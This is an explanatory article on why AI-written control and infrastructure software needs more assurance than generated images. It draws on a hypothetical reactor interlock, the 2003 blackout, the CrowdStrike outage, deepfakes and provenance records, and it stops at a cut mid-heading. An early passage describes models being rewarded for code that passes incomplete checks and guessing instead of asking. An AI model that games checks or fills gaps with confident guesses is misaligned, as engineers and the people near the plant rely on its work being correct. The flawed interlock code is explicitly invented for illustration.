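# Assuring AI-generated work: why control and infrastructure software is held to a stricter standard than images

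## What is AI-generated work, and what does assuring it mean?

AI-generated work is any artefact, such as text, images or program code, that an AI model produces in response to a request in ordinary language. One user might ask a model for a poster for a Saturday concert. Another might ask the same model for an interlock on a chemical reactor, which is logic that blocks or stops an action, in this case the flow of acid into a tank, unless stated conditions hold. The model produces both quickly, and both look competent. The concert promoter can check the date and the spelling of the soprano's name, then send the poster to the printer. A chemical plant that checked its interlock as briefly would be negligent by the ordinary standards of its industry. Why does the interlock need more checking than the poster?

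Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in use. The amount of evidence the interlock needs depends partly on how the model came to write it.

### How a language model writes code

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a language model learns patterns from very large amounts of data, rather than being programmed instruction by instruction. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever the model makes a mistake. Post-training then refines the model. For code, developers often reward the model when its program passes an automatic check. This improves its programming a good deal, but an incorrect program that passes an incomplete check earns the same reward as a correct one.

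The model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a symbol. As Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Pass@k*, at each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything it has written so far, and draws one from that distribution. Nothing in this process compares the program with a real tank. Developers can add checks around it, and coding agents (models that can use tools) run their own code and tests and revise what fails. This helps with errors that the tests can expose.

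Why should fluent output be wrong at all? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical answer. They turn the model into a judge: it counts an answer as valid if it gives that answer more than a certain probability, and it faces a mixture of half valid answers and half random errors. They then prove a link between judging and writing:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid answers ÷ number of plausible wrong ones) − δ

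Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and it tends to be small after pre-training. The ratio is also small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. So a model that cannot tell good answers of some kind from bad ones will also write bad ones, even if its training data contained no errors. The problem is worst for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Control engineering has many facts of this kind, such as the value that one make of sensor sends when its cable breaks.

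According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training does not remove the problem because most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing maximises the score. The programming equivalent is a model that fills a gap in the requirements with something that looks reasonable when it should ask. Putting every relevant fact in the request does not fully solve the problem either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models forced choices in which a tempting option broke a physical or procedural constraint stated in the prompt, and found that models can have the facts they need and still follow the wrong line of reasoning.

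Giving a model the same request twice may also produce two different programs. Because the model draws its tokens partly at random, the second program may differ only in a variable name or may use another algorithm. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero the model should always take the likeliest token, but its answers can still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He gave a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

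He traced the cause to arithmetic. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum. That difference is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. With rewritten arithmetic routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of those routines took 42 seconds to do a job that the standard software finished in 26.

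People who run a model on their own machines can therefore get repeatable output, with some trade-off. Customers of the big commercial services have less choice. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of the code they write, notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces accept only the default temperature for their reasoning models.

AI-generated programs can vary without being wrong. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between six and eleven different versions of a program at temperature zero, and all of them were correct. The versions differed in names, layout and comments. But testing one version doesn't guarantee that the next will work, even if the prompt is identical, so an engineer has to examine and approve a particular file rather than just the prompt.

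### The reactor interlock

*Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the automation company ABB that turns a plant's written requirements into control logic. One sample text concerns a reactor in a plant that makes ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser. A level transmitter, LT-104, measures how full the reactor is. Acid may flow in only while the level is between 20% and 90% of capacity.

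Logic of this kind runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats one short routine, called a scan, for as long as the plant operates. In each scan, the PLC reads all its input signals, such as the tank level, runs its program on those values, and then sets its outputs, which open and close valves or start and stop motors. A scan typically takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, according to Koziolek and colleagues.

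Suppose that a model, asked for the interlock, returns this:

```
IF LT104_OK THEN
    Level := LT104_Reading;
END_IF;
AcidPermit := (Level > 20.0) AND (Level < 90.0);
```

`LT104_OK` is true while the transmitter's signal is sound. The first three lines update the stored level only when the signal is sound, so if it fails, the program keeps the last good reading. The last line determines whether acid may flow. If the cable breaks when the tank is 60% full and the level keeps rising by one percentage point a minute, the tank reaches 90% half an hour later. By then a PLC scanning twice a second has correctly calculated 3,600 times that the stored value of 60 lies between 20 and 90. The valve is therefore still open when the tank fills completely ten minutes later.

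This flaw is a made-up example. ABB's paper reports nothing like it, and in ABB's own run the model set the limits of 20 and 90 correctly. The mistake is believable, however, because holding the last value is good practice elsewhere. On an operator's screen, for example, it stops a number from flickering when a signal drops out for a moment. The mistake is also hard to catch, because tests at 10%, 50%, 95% and the exact limits all use a healthy sensor and so give the right result. Nor would a tester find it by reading the requirement, which refers to the tank's level. The program has only a signal that usually reports that level, and the requirement doesn't specify what should happen when the signal differs from the actual level.

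The example also treats the interlock as a safety function, meaning one meant to bring a process to a safe state, or keep it there, when a hazard arises. In a real plant, whether the interlock counted as a safety function would depend on an analysis of the hazards and the tank's other protections.

### The vocabulary of assurance

Safety here means physical safety. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partners in six other countries, uses the word to refer to the control of equipment that can harm people or property. Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks, including PLCs, that monitor or control physical equipment. Software is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage.

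Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the reliability of an AI system as the extent to which it functions as its developer or user intends, and this definition also works for a PLC program. A system can have one of these properties and lack another. An interlock that jams shut and never admits any acid cannot overfill the tank, but it is unreliable and useless to the plant. If an intruder changes the upper limit from 90 to 99, the plant has a security failure, which becomes a safety failure when the tank fills.

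A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a tank of acid filling past its limit. Risk combines the probability of a harmful event with the size of its consequences. Keeping people away from the tank does not change the hazard, but it lowers the risk because an overflow would injure fewer of them.

Verification checks a product against its written specification. Validation checks whether the product and its specification suit the real need. The reactor code passes the most obvious verification, tests based on the sentence about 20% and 90%. An engineer who asks what the valve will do if LT-104 fails has started validation, and finds a missing requirement before a faulty line of code.

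Traceability means recorded links from each hazard and requirement to the code and tests that address it. If the plant's list of hazards includes "tank overfills while the level signal is lost", somebody following the links from that entry will find that no test covers it. But the links will all look complete if nobody thought to list the hazard, so traceability depends on how thorough the hazard analysis is.

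An assurance case combines these materials into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety. For the reactor, the top claim might be that the interlock will stop the acid before the tank overfills. That claim would rest on narrower claims that the valve closes at 90%, closes when the level is unknown, and closes fast enough. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, and the invented code has evidence only for the first. How rigorous the evidence must be depends on the function's integrity level, a grade that engineers assign according to the risk.

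At present, the plant needs evidence about the interlock itself and cannot rely on the quality of the model instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI helps substantially with writing and debugging code, but that the code often includes bugs. It also found, in February 2026, that no technique for making AI more reliable could yet ensure the reliability that critical domains require.

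### Generated components and embedded models

AI can enter a plant in two ways. The reactor code is a generated component, which means an AI wrote it before use and it has been fixed since. The model's randomness affected only the writing of the code, and the PLC will treat the same inputs in the same way on every scan. An embedded model runs inside the working system, such as a neural network that estimates the tank level from a camera image and controls the valve. Engineers can read and test the exact code that will run in a generated component, but an embedded model has no short list of instructions to read, and its accuracy can decline as plant conditions move away from its training data.

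Many rules on "AI in safety" concern embedded models, so their scope needs checking before they are applied to generated code. The main international document on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design or develop safety functions. The reactor code belongs to the last group. But the introduction, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives the document's purpose as helping developers to apply AI "as part of safety functions", and much of the contents list is about topics such as training data, drift and attacks on models. This emphasis on embedded models may be easing a little, as a project notice from the German standards body,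 DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, describes a planned successor that also covers AI that helps to verify safety functions.

*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a commentary by the German occupational-safety body KAN on the draft of the ISO/IEC document, reports that the draft treated AI within a safety function as highly critical and AI used during development as less so. That ranking is reasonable to a point, because development leaves time for people to inspect the result, but it is no reason to trust the reactor code if nobody inspects it.

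CISA warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The warning covers a model that decides whether to open the acid valve while the plant is running. It does not forbid an engineer to have a model draft the interlock and then check the draft. The distinction is less clear when an AI system keeps rewriting control logic on a live plant, because each version is fixed once written but may run before anybody has read it. For that arrangement, CISA recommends safety thresholds, independent sensor readings and points at which a person must step in.

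## Why does the same mistake cost more in a control system than in an image?

The interlock needs more checking than the poster because a mistake in it can do far more harm. The argument has four premises. Any author, human or machine, makes some mistakes, and some of them get past review. Risk depends on the size of the harm as well as the error rate, so two kinds of work with the same error rate can carry very different risks. A mistake left in control or infrastructure software can usually do more harm than one left in an image. People should put more effort into checking where checking prevents more harm. If these premises are true, control software needs more evidence before use than a poster does, even when the same model produces both and gets each wrong equally often.

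Whether a mistake does more harm in a control system than in an image depends on how each is used. It matters how bad an accident would be, how often the flaw could cause one, and how many copies are running. It also matters whether anyone can see the fault, how long they have to react, and whether they can undo the damage. Other systems may depend on the faulty one, attackers may look for the fault, and the people at risk may never have agreed to the danger.

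### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a model produces posters and interlock programs, and one in every hundred of each has a serious flaw. If human reviewers catch 90% of the flaws in both, then on average one poster in every thousand and one program in every thousand will still have a serious flaw after review.

A flawed poster costs $500 to reprint. The expected loss on the hundred posters is 0.1 × $500 = $50, or 50 cents per poster.

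Each interlock program runs at 50 sites, and each site needs it to prevent an overflow once in ten years, which makes five times a year in total. A flawed program fails every time, because its flaw is a systematic fault, meaning a mistake in design or code that causes failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. The expected number of accidents from the hundred programs is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 a year until somebody finds the flaw. At $20 million an accident, the expected loss is $10 million a year, or $100,000 per program.

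So errors in the interlocks cost 200,000 times as much in a year as errors in the posters cost in total, even though the error rate and quality of review are the same. The cost of a single failure accounts for a factor of 40,000. The number of sites and how often the interlocks are needed together account for the remaining factor of five.

The same figures show how much checking is worth paying for. A second review that caught 90% of the remaining flaws would save 45 cents a poster, which buys less than a minute of a proofreader's time at $30 an hour. It would save $90,000 a year on each interlock program, enough to employ an engineer for several months.

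Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change to the interlock example | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No change | $10 million a year |
| An accident costs $20,000 | $10,000 a year |
| The program runs at one site | $200,000 a year |
| Each site needs the interlock once in 100 years | $1 million a year |
| The model makes a tenth as many mistakes | $1 million a year |
| Review catches 99% of flaws | $1 million a year |
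| A separate shut-off works nine times in ten | $1 million a year |
| The company fixes every site right after the first accident | About $2 million in total |

Severity has the largest effect because it varies the most, from the cost of a reprint to that of a disaster. Even a model that made a tenth as many mistakes would leave a loss of $1 million a year. Better writing and review alone would reduce the loss from the interlocks to $50 a year only if no more than one program in 200 million were flawed, which is a good reason to work on the other rows as well. Finding a flaw quickly helps a lot because the first accident would come after about ten weeks on average, and a prompt repair would prevent the rest.

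The expected loss from the interlocks remains far higher even if the poster error costs more or the accident costs less. If nobody noticed the wrong date and the promoter had to refund $30,000 of tickets, the expected loss per hundred posters would rise to $3,000, but the loss from the interlocks would still be more than 3,000 times as large. The accident might also cost less than $20 million. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) makes decisions, put the value of preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001. HSE used this figure to compare safety measures, not to state what anybody's life is worth. With one death per accident and no other damage, the expected loss from the interlocks would still be £500,000 a year.

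Assuming equally good review probably understates the interlock's expected loss. A wrong date is visible on a poster, but a reviewer of the reactor code has to notice that an instruction is missing. If review caught only half of the interlock flaws, the expected loss would be $50 million a year. However, the reactor code would fail only when it lost its level signal, so its expected loss would be lower than that of a program that failed every time.

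### A hidden fault: the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the official U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, gives estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the cost in the United States. One contributor was a program meant to alert operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, when important equipment developed a problem. The program did not control anything itself.

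At 14:14 the program stalled while processing an alarm. FirstEnergy had nothing to alert operators when the alarm program itself failed, and for over an hour nobody in the control room realised what had happened. At 14:41 the main server failed too, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The stalled alarm program moved with them, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason. Meanwhile, many of the control room's charts kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid measurement, much as the reactor code would keep using a level of 60%.

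Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Other grid operators phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted the calls because their own outdated information suggested all was well. In the inquiry's simulations, the grid was within its safe limits just before the first of these lines failed. The uncontrolled cascade began about an hour after that failure, so the operators had some time to react but didn't know they needed to.

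Other systems leave no time to correct a mistake. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard that covers infrastructure and software as well as weapons, puts software functions in its top control category if they can act on hazardous equipment before anyone could detect a problem and step in.

GE Energy, which made the alarm software, took about eight weeks to find the fault. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), two processes could write to the same data at once, within a window of milliseconds, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Engineers had to slow the system down to reproduce the fault. The software had run for more than three million hours without showing it, but more than 100 utilities used the product, and 100 systems running continuously accumulate that many hours in under three and a half years.

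GE's Mike Unum doubted that more testing would have exposed the fault. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, blamed the makers of critical systems for neglecting known methods of building robust software. The two views are compatible. Thousands more hours of ordinary testing may do little to expose a fault that appears only when two events fall within milliseconds of each other, but an analysis of how the processes share data could reveal it without running the software.

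The fault was one of several causes of the blackout. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall and had not studied its own network properly. The regional coordinator, MISO, was without its main analysis tools for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst fixed a problem but forgot to switch the automatic mode back on before going to lunch. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation.

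Given NERC's objection, the whole $4 billion to $10 billion can't be attributed to one coding error. The objection also shows that the cost of a fault in a connected system is hard to estimate in advance, because the damage depends on what else goes wrong that day. CISA similarly warns that AI models embedded in operational technology may link actions more tightly and so raise the risk of cascading failure.

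### Many copies of one fault: the CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that large organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update that crashed Windows computers running Falcon. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

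CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 input fields, when the program supplied only 20 inputs. For months this did no harm, because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the program never tried to read the missing input. The 12 automated test cases also had wildcards there. On 19 July a new rule required a comparison with the 21st input. The program read past the end of its list, and because it ran deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed.

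An automatic checker had approved the new rule, but the checker, like the rule, was built on the false assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs, so it could not catch the mistake. CrowdStrike also had no staged rollout that would have sent such rules to a few machines first.

CrowdStrike classified the update as configuration data, not code. New versions of the Falcon program went through a long series of tests, including Microsoft's certification. The rules that Falcon read were checked less, although a bad rule could crash the same computers.

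The CrowdStrike outage disrupted hospitals within hours. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned hospital networks from the internet and detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. They judged that 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans, directly involved patient care. They could not identify some of the services, and their method could not show whether any patient was harmed.

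The outage also disrupted emergency services. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that state troopers in Alaska had to publish alternatives to the 911 emergency number. In Phoenix, staff still answered emergency calls but recorded the details by hand. The fault did less damage where people could fall back on paper and telephones.

The faulty CrowdStrike update was also hard to undo. A promoter can email a corrected poster to the printer in a minute. Tully and colleagues explain that a crashed computer could not download the repair, so somebody needed direct access to each machine. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

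CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts, with a waiting period between stages. This should work well for a fault that crashes a computer almost at once. It would help much less with the hypothetical interlock, because a month's trial at one site would have about one chance in 120 of including a situation where the interlock had to act. The flawed program would almost certainly pass the trial, and the company would then install it at the other 49 sites.

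### Attackers and bystanders

The examples so far assume that chance decides when a fault meets its trigger, but an attacker can choose the moment. An attacker has little to gain from a soprano's misspelt name. However, if someone knew about the flaw in the interlock and could make the tanks overfill at all 50 sites, the ten-year wait between demands would no longer protect anybody. The expected loss from one such attack would be 0.1 × 50 × $20 million = $100 million.

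Software that many organisations share attracts attackers because it can give them access to those organisations' systems. GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, attributes the CrowdStrike outage to human error but compares it with the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders breached several federal networks through a network-management product that many federal agencies used. A supplier with access to thousands of computers can spread an honest mistake or an intruder's code to them in much the same way.

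Consent can also change which risks are acceptable, even when the expected loss stays the same. The promoter who skips a proofread mostly risks their own money. People who live beside a chemical plant did not choose its control software, and most of them get little of the saving from a cheaper interlock. HSE describes one approach to regulation that starts from everyone's right to a certain level of protection. The regulator sets a maximum risk to any individual, and any higher risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. A plant could therefore be unacceptable even if its products were worth more than the expected cost of its accidents.

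Public expectations can raise the standard further. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for companies that run certain adventure activities. HSE acknowledges that the historic risk of death was low and that licensing was normally reserved for dangers on the scale of explosives or nuclear plants. But the public wanted a very high standard of care for children in the charge of paid providers.

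### How far the argument goes

The argument supports requiring more evidence where failure would have worse consequences, but not all infrastructure code is critical. If a script at the fertiliser plant emails the wrong monthly production total, somebody sends a correction. CISA gives a fictional example of an AI system that predicts faults in an industrial generator, and the risk it names is that the owner might replace equipment too early. That would waste money, but it is much less serious than an acid tank overflowing.

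A harmless-sounding label doesn't make something safe. FirstEnergy's alarm program could not switch power lines, and CrowdStrike's rule was only configuration data. To grade the risk of either properly, an engineer would have had to ask who relied on it and what they would do if it failed. By the same test, some images, including certain deepfakes, are riskier than a good deal of code.

The argument gives no reason to think that AI is a worse author than a person. The calculation depends only on the author's error rate, which was the same for the posters and the interlocks. The blackout and the CrowdStrike outage both came from organisations that tested their software, and neither involved AI-written code. If a model made half as many mistakes per program as a human engineer, its interlocks would need less checking than the engineer's, but still far more than a poster. However, a plant that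 used the model to write ten times as many programs would end up with five times as many flaws.

A more serious difficulty is that the 1% error rate and the 90% catch rate are invented, and a plant that uses a new model for a new kind of task may have no good figures to replace them. HSE demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially where harm would be irreversible, and it sometimes gives more weight to the consequences of an accident than to its likelihood. This caution is reasonable for an acid tank next to a town, but applied to everything, it would justify almost any amount of checking, because one can imagine nearly any piece of software leading to a disaster.

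Caution has its own risks, so HSE also asks whether a measure against one danger would increase another. A plant that takes an extra year to check its new interlock may rely on an older, worse one in the meantime. CrowdStrike's staged rollouts involve the same trade-off, since the last machines to be updated wait longer for protection against new attacks.

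## Are creative uses of AI really low-risk?

Comparing the interlock with a concert poster may make creative uses look safer than they are, because a poster is about as harmless as a generated image can be. Similar models can also produce a fake nude of a colleague, a relative's cloned voice asking for money, or a video of a politician giving a speech that never happened. People made all three on a large scale in 2025 and 2026.

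### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic generated or altered image, video or recording of a real person. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the resulting deepfakes publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

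Two estimates differ on how many of the images were sexual. The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and found that about 65% were sexualised, which implies just over three million in total. The Center included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, which probably explains part of the difference.

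The nonprofit's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts total output over the study's 11 days at 4.6 million images, so the sample implies about 23,000 sexualised images of children. With only 101 cases, chance alone could make the true figure about a fifth higher or lower. Neither estimate measured consent directly, although some of the women objected publicly.

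Counts of illegal material are harder to interpret. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that analysts identified 8,029 criminal AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The foundation warns that the total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so the figures don't establish a 260-fold rise in the number of videos in existence. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, more than the 4,512 found in all of 2025.

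Reports from victims support this. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* describes a service that lets children report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports in which the child believed somebody had faked the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may have come from ordinary editing software rather than AI.

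### Fraud and election advertising

The FBI published its first figures on AI-related fraud in 2026. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025, from schemes that used things such as cloned voices, false profiles and forged identity documents. That was about 2% of all complaints to the FBI's complaint centre that year and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, based on PPC Land's overall figures.

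The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, but AI may not be the reason. Investment scams made up about 71% of AI-related losses and 41% of losses overall, based on figures in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so the two groups contain different mixes of fraud. The FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI, so its count would miss victims who never suspected a cloned voice and include those who wrongly suspected one. The FBI thinks the figure may be too low.

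For elections, there is good evidence about spending and much less about harm. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports, citing the journalism institute Poynter, that the $187 million US total was more than 3,000 times that of 2024 and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

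For *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads by searching for disclaimers, following news reports, and having its own staff flag likely cases. It takes the cost of each ad from estimates by the tracking firm AdImpact. The group calls its total an undercount because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI. But Rogelberg notes that some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, so the total is too high as a measure of deception.

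Other ads were fabrications. One by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed his opponent James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue. The Express Tribune (2026) describes another, from the Republican senators' campaign committee, in which an AI-generated Talarico recites social media posts he wrote years earlier. A fact-checker could match the posts to his account, even though he never filmed the video.

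Whether such ads change votes is uncertain. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their effect was "yet to be seen". FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports growing evidence that the ads may backfire on the campaigns that run them. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that an ad may influence some voters even when they recognise it as AI, and that others may stop believing anything. The case that creative AI does grave harm is therefore strongest for sexual deepfakes and fraud, where the victims are identifiable people.

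### When the harm comes from success

A faulty interlock causes harm by malfunctioning. Everyone involved wants the valve to close at 90%, but it stays open. The harm from a deepfake usually comes from misuse, since its maker wanted a convincing picture and got one.

The earlier calculation for posters and interlocks counted only malfunctions, so a flawless voice clone would have scored zero. A fuller version has two terms:

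expected harm = (chance of a flaw × harm if it fails) + (chance of misuse × harm if it works)

Testing for correctness reduces the risk of faulty output. It does little to reduce the risk of misuse and can increase it, because fixing a model's badly drawn hands also improves its deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts report that much of the AI-generated child sexual abuse material they now see looks the same as photographs.

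Testers can help by asking a model for forbidden images and checking that it refuses. According to the foundation, the British government plans to let designated bodies do this for sexual images of children. Once a company's requirements include "never undress a real person", a deepfake that does so counts as a malfunction of the service, even though the picture matches the user's request.

Software can also do harm when it works as intended. A saboteur might ask a model for a program that overfills an acid tank and freezes the operators' charts, and checking that program for bugs would only help the saboteur.

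### Consent, filters and labels

Sexual deepfakes can do harm without deceiving anybody. The woman in the picture is humiliated even if every viewer knows it is fake, so labelling it "AI-generated" solves very little. A rule against making or sharing such images without the consent of the person shown addresses the harm better. Britain and the EU have also moved to ban "nudification" apps altogether.

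Refusal filters enforce such rules by checking the user's request, the finished image or both, and blocking violations. Their effect depends on what the company prohibits. After X barred its public Grok account from showing real people in revealing clothing "such as bikinis", Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app or website.

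Filters also refuse some harmless requests and let some abusive ones through. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are for sexual deepfakes, and its filter makes the right decision 99% of the time. It will block 99 of the 100 but also refuse about 10,000 harmless requests. A looser filter would annoy fewer customers but let more abuse through. People who download an open model can also run it on their own computers without the company's filter. The foundation links the rise in abuse videos partly to the open-source video models that appeared in 2025.

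Labels are more useful where the harm depends on deception, as long as the maker uses them and viewers notice them. In the committee's Talarico ad, "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a lower corner. A fraudster will leave the label off, so the best defence against a cloned voice may be to hang up and ring the relative on a known number, which works however good the clone is.

### How provenance records work

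A provenance record is signed data about a file's origin. Some cameras, editing programs and image generators write these records using a shared standard called C2PA. When a photographer takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the image data. The camera stores the hash in a record with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key. A viewer's software checks the signature with a matching public key, and uses a certificate to check whose key it is. It then recalculates the picture's hash. If somebody has swapped a face since the camera signed the record, the two hashes will differ. An editing program can add its own signed entry, so a newspaper can show that it only cropped a photograph.

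The record is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites discard it when they compress uploads. An invisible watermark in the pixels can sometimes link the image to a stored copy of the record, but a determined forger may be able to damage the watermark too.

A missing record is weak evidence that a picture is fake when most genuine pictures have no record either. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures are fakes without records, and 10% of the 990 genuine ones have records. Of the 901 pictures without a record, 10 are fake, so a missing record raises the chance of a fake only from 1% to 1.1%. If 99% of the genuine pictures had records, a missing one would raise the chance to about 50%.

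Even a valid record shows only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, not that the scene was real. A camera will correctly sign a photograph of a screen displaying a deepfake. A genuine photograph of one flood can circulate with a caption about another. A thief who extracts a camera's secret key can sign forgeries that pass the check until the maker cancels the certificate.

Provenance records therefore do more to help honest people prove that their pictures are genuine than to expose liars. They could greatly help a candidate whose real speech an opponent dismisses as AI, but a woman whom Grok had undressed in a fake image would gain almost nothing from an accurate record of which model made it.

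### Why the medium doesn't settle the risk

Some pictures need to be as accurate as control software, and some software needs hardly any checking:

| Artefact and use | How harm could arise | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| AI-sharpened scan, used for a diagnosis | A small tumour disappears, or a false one appears | Tests on scans with known diagnoses |
| Generated wiring diagram, used to connect a pump | A wire goes to the wrong terminal | An independent check, and tests before anyone switches on the power |
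| AI-enhanced security video, used in court | The program guesses a digit of a number plate, or somebody fakes the scene | Access to the original, a provenance record, and tests of the enhancer |
| Code for a single-player game | A character falls through the floor | Ordinary play-testing |
| Code for coloured lights in a gallery | The wrong colour appears | A look at the lights |

The scan and the wiring diagram do harm in the same way as the interlock, by being wrong when somebody relies on them. The court video can do harm either way, and each kind of harm needs its own remedy. A provenance record might show that someone had enhanced the video, but not whether the digit was right.

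The low-risk examples can also stop being low-risk. If the gallery's code moves a heavy steel arm among the visitors, it is control software, even though it is part of an artwork. Some online games install anti-cheating software that runs as deep inside Windows as CrowdStrike's program did, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer.

It makes sense to classify AI-generated work by its use and by how it would cause harm. If people would be hurt because the work failed, they need evidence that it is correct, and stronger evidence when the damage would be greater. Work that would cause harm by functioning as intended needs controls on who may make it, whom it may depict and how others can check it.

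The contrast between the interlock and the poster still holds for mistakes, but it does not show that images in general are low-risk and software is high-risk. An image service with millions of users may need stricter controls than a script that emails a plant's monthly production total. However, proving that the service's pictures match their prompts would do little to protect the people shown in them.

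## How do engineers decide how much proof a system needs?

Engineers start with a hazard, such as a reactor overfilling with acid, and estimate how often it would cause an accident if nothing stopped it. They compare that rate with the highest rate they are willing to accept. The gap determines how reliable a safety function has to be, and therefore its integrity level. Functions with higher integrity levels need more checking.

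Three standards take this approach. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic safety systems in general and grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262 does the same for road vehicles, using automotive safety integrity levels from ASIL A to ASIL D. DO-178C grades aircraft software from E up to A, and engineers usually call these grades design assurance levels (DALs).

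### From a hazard to a SIL

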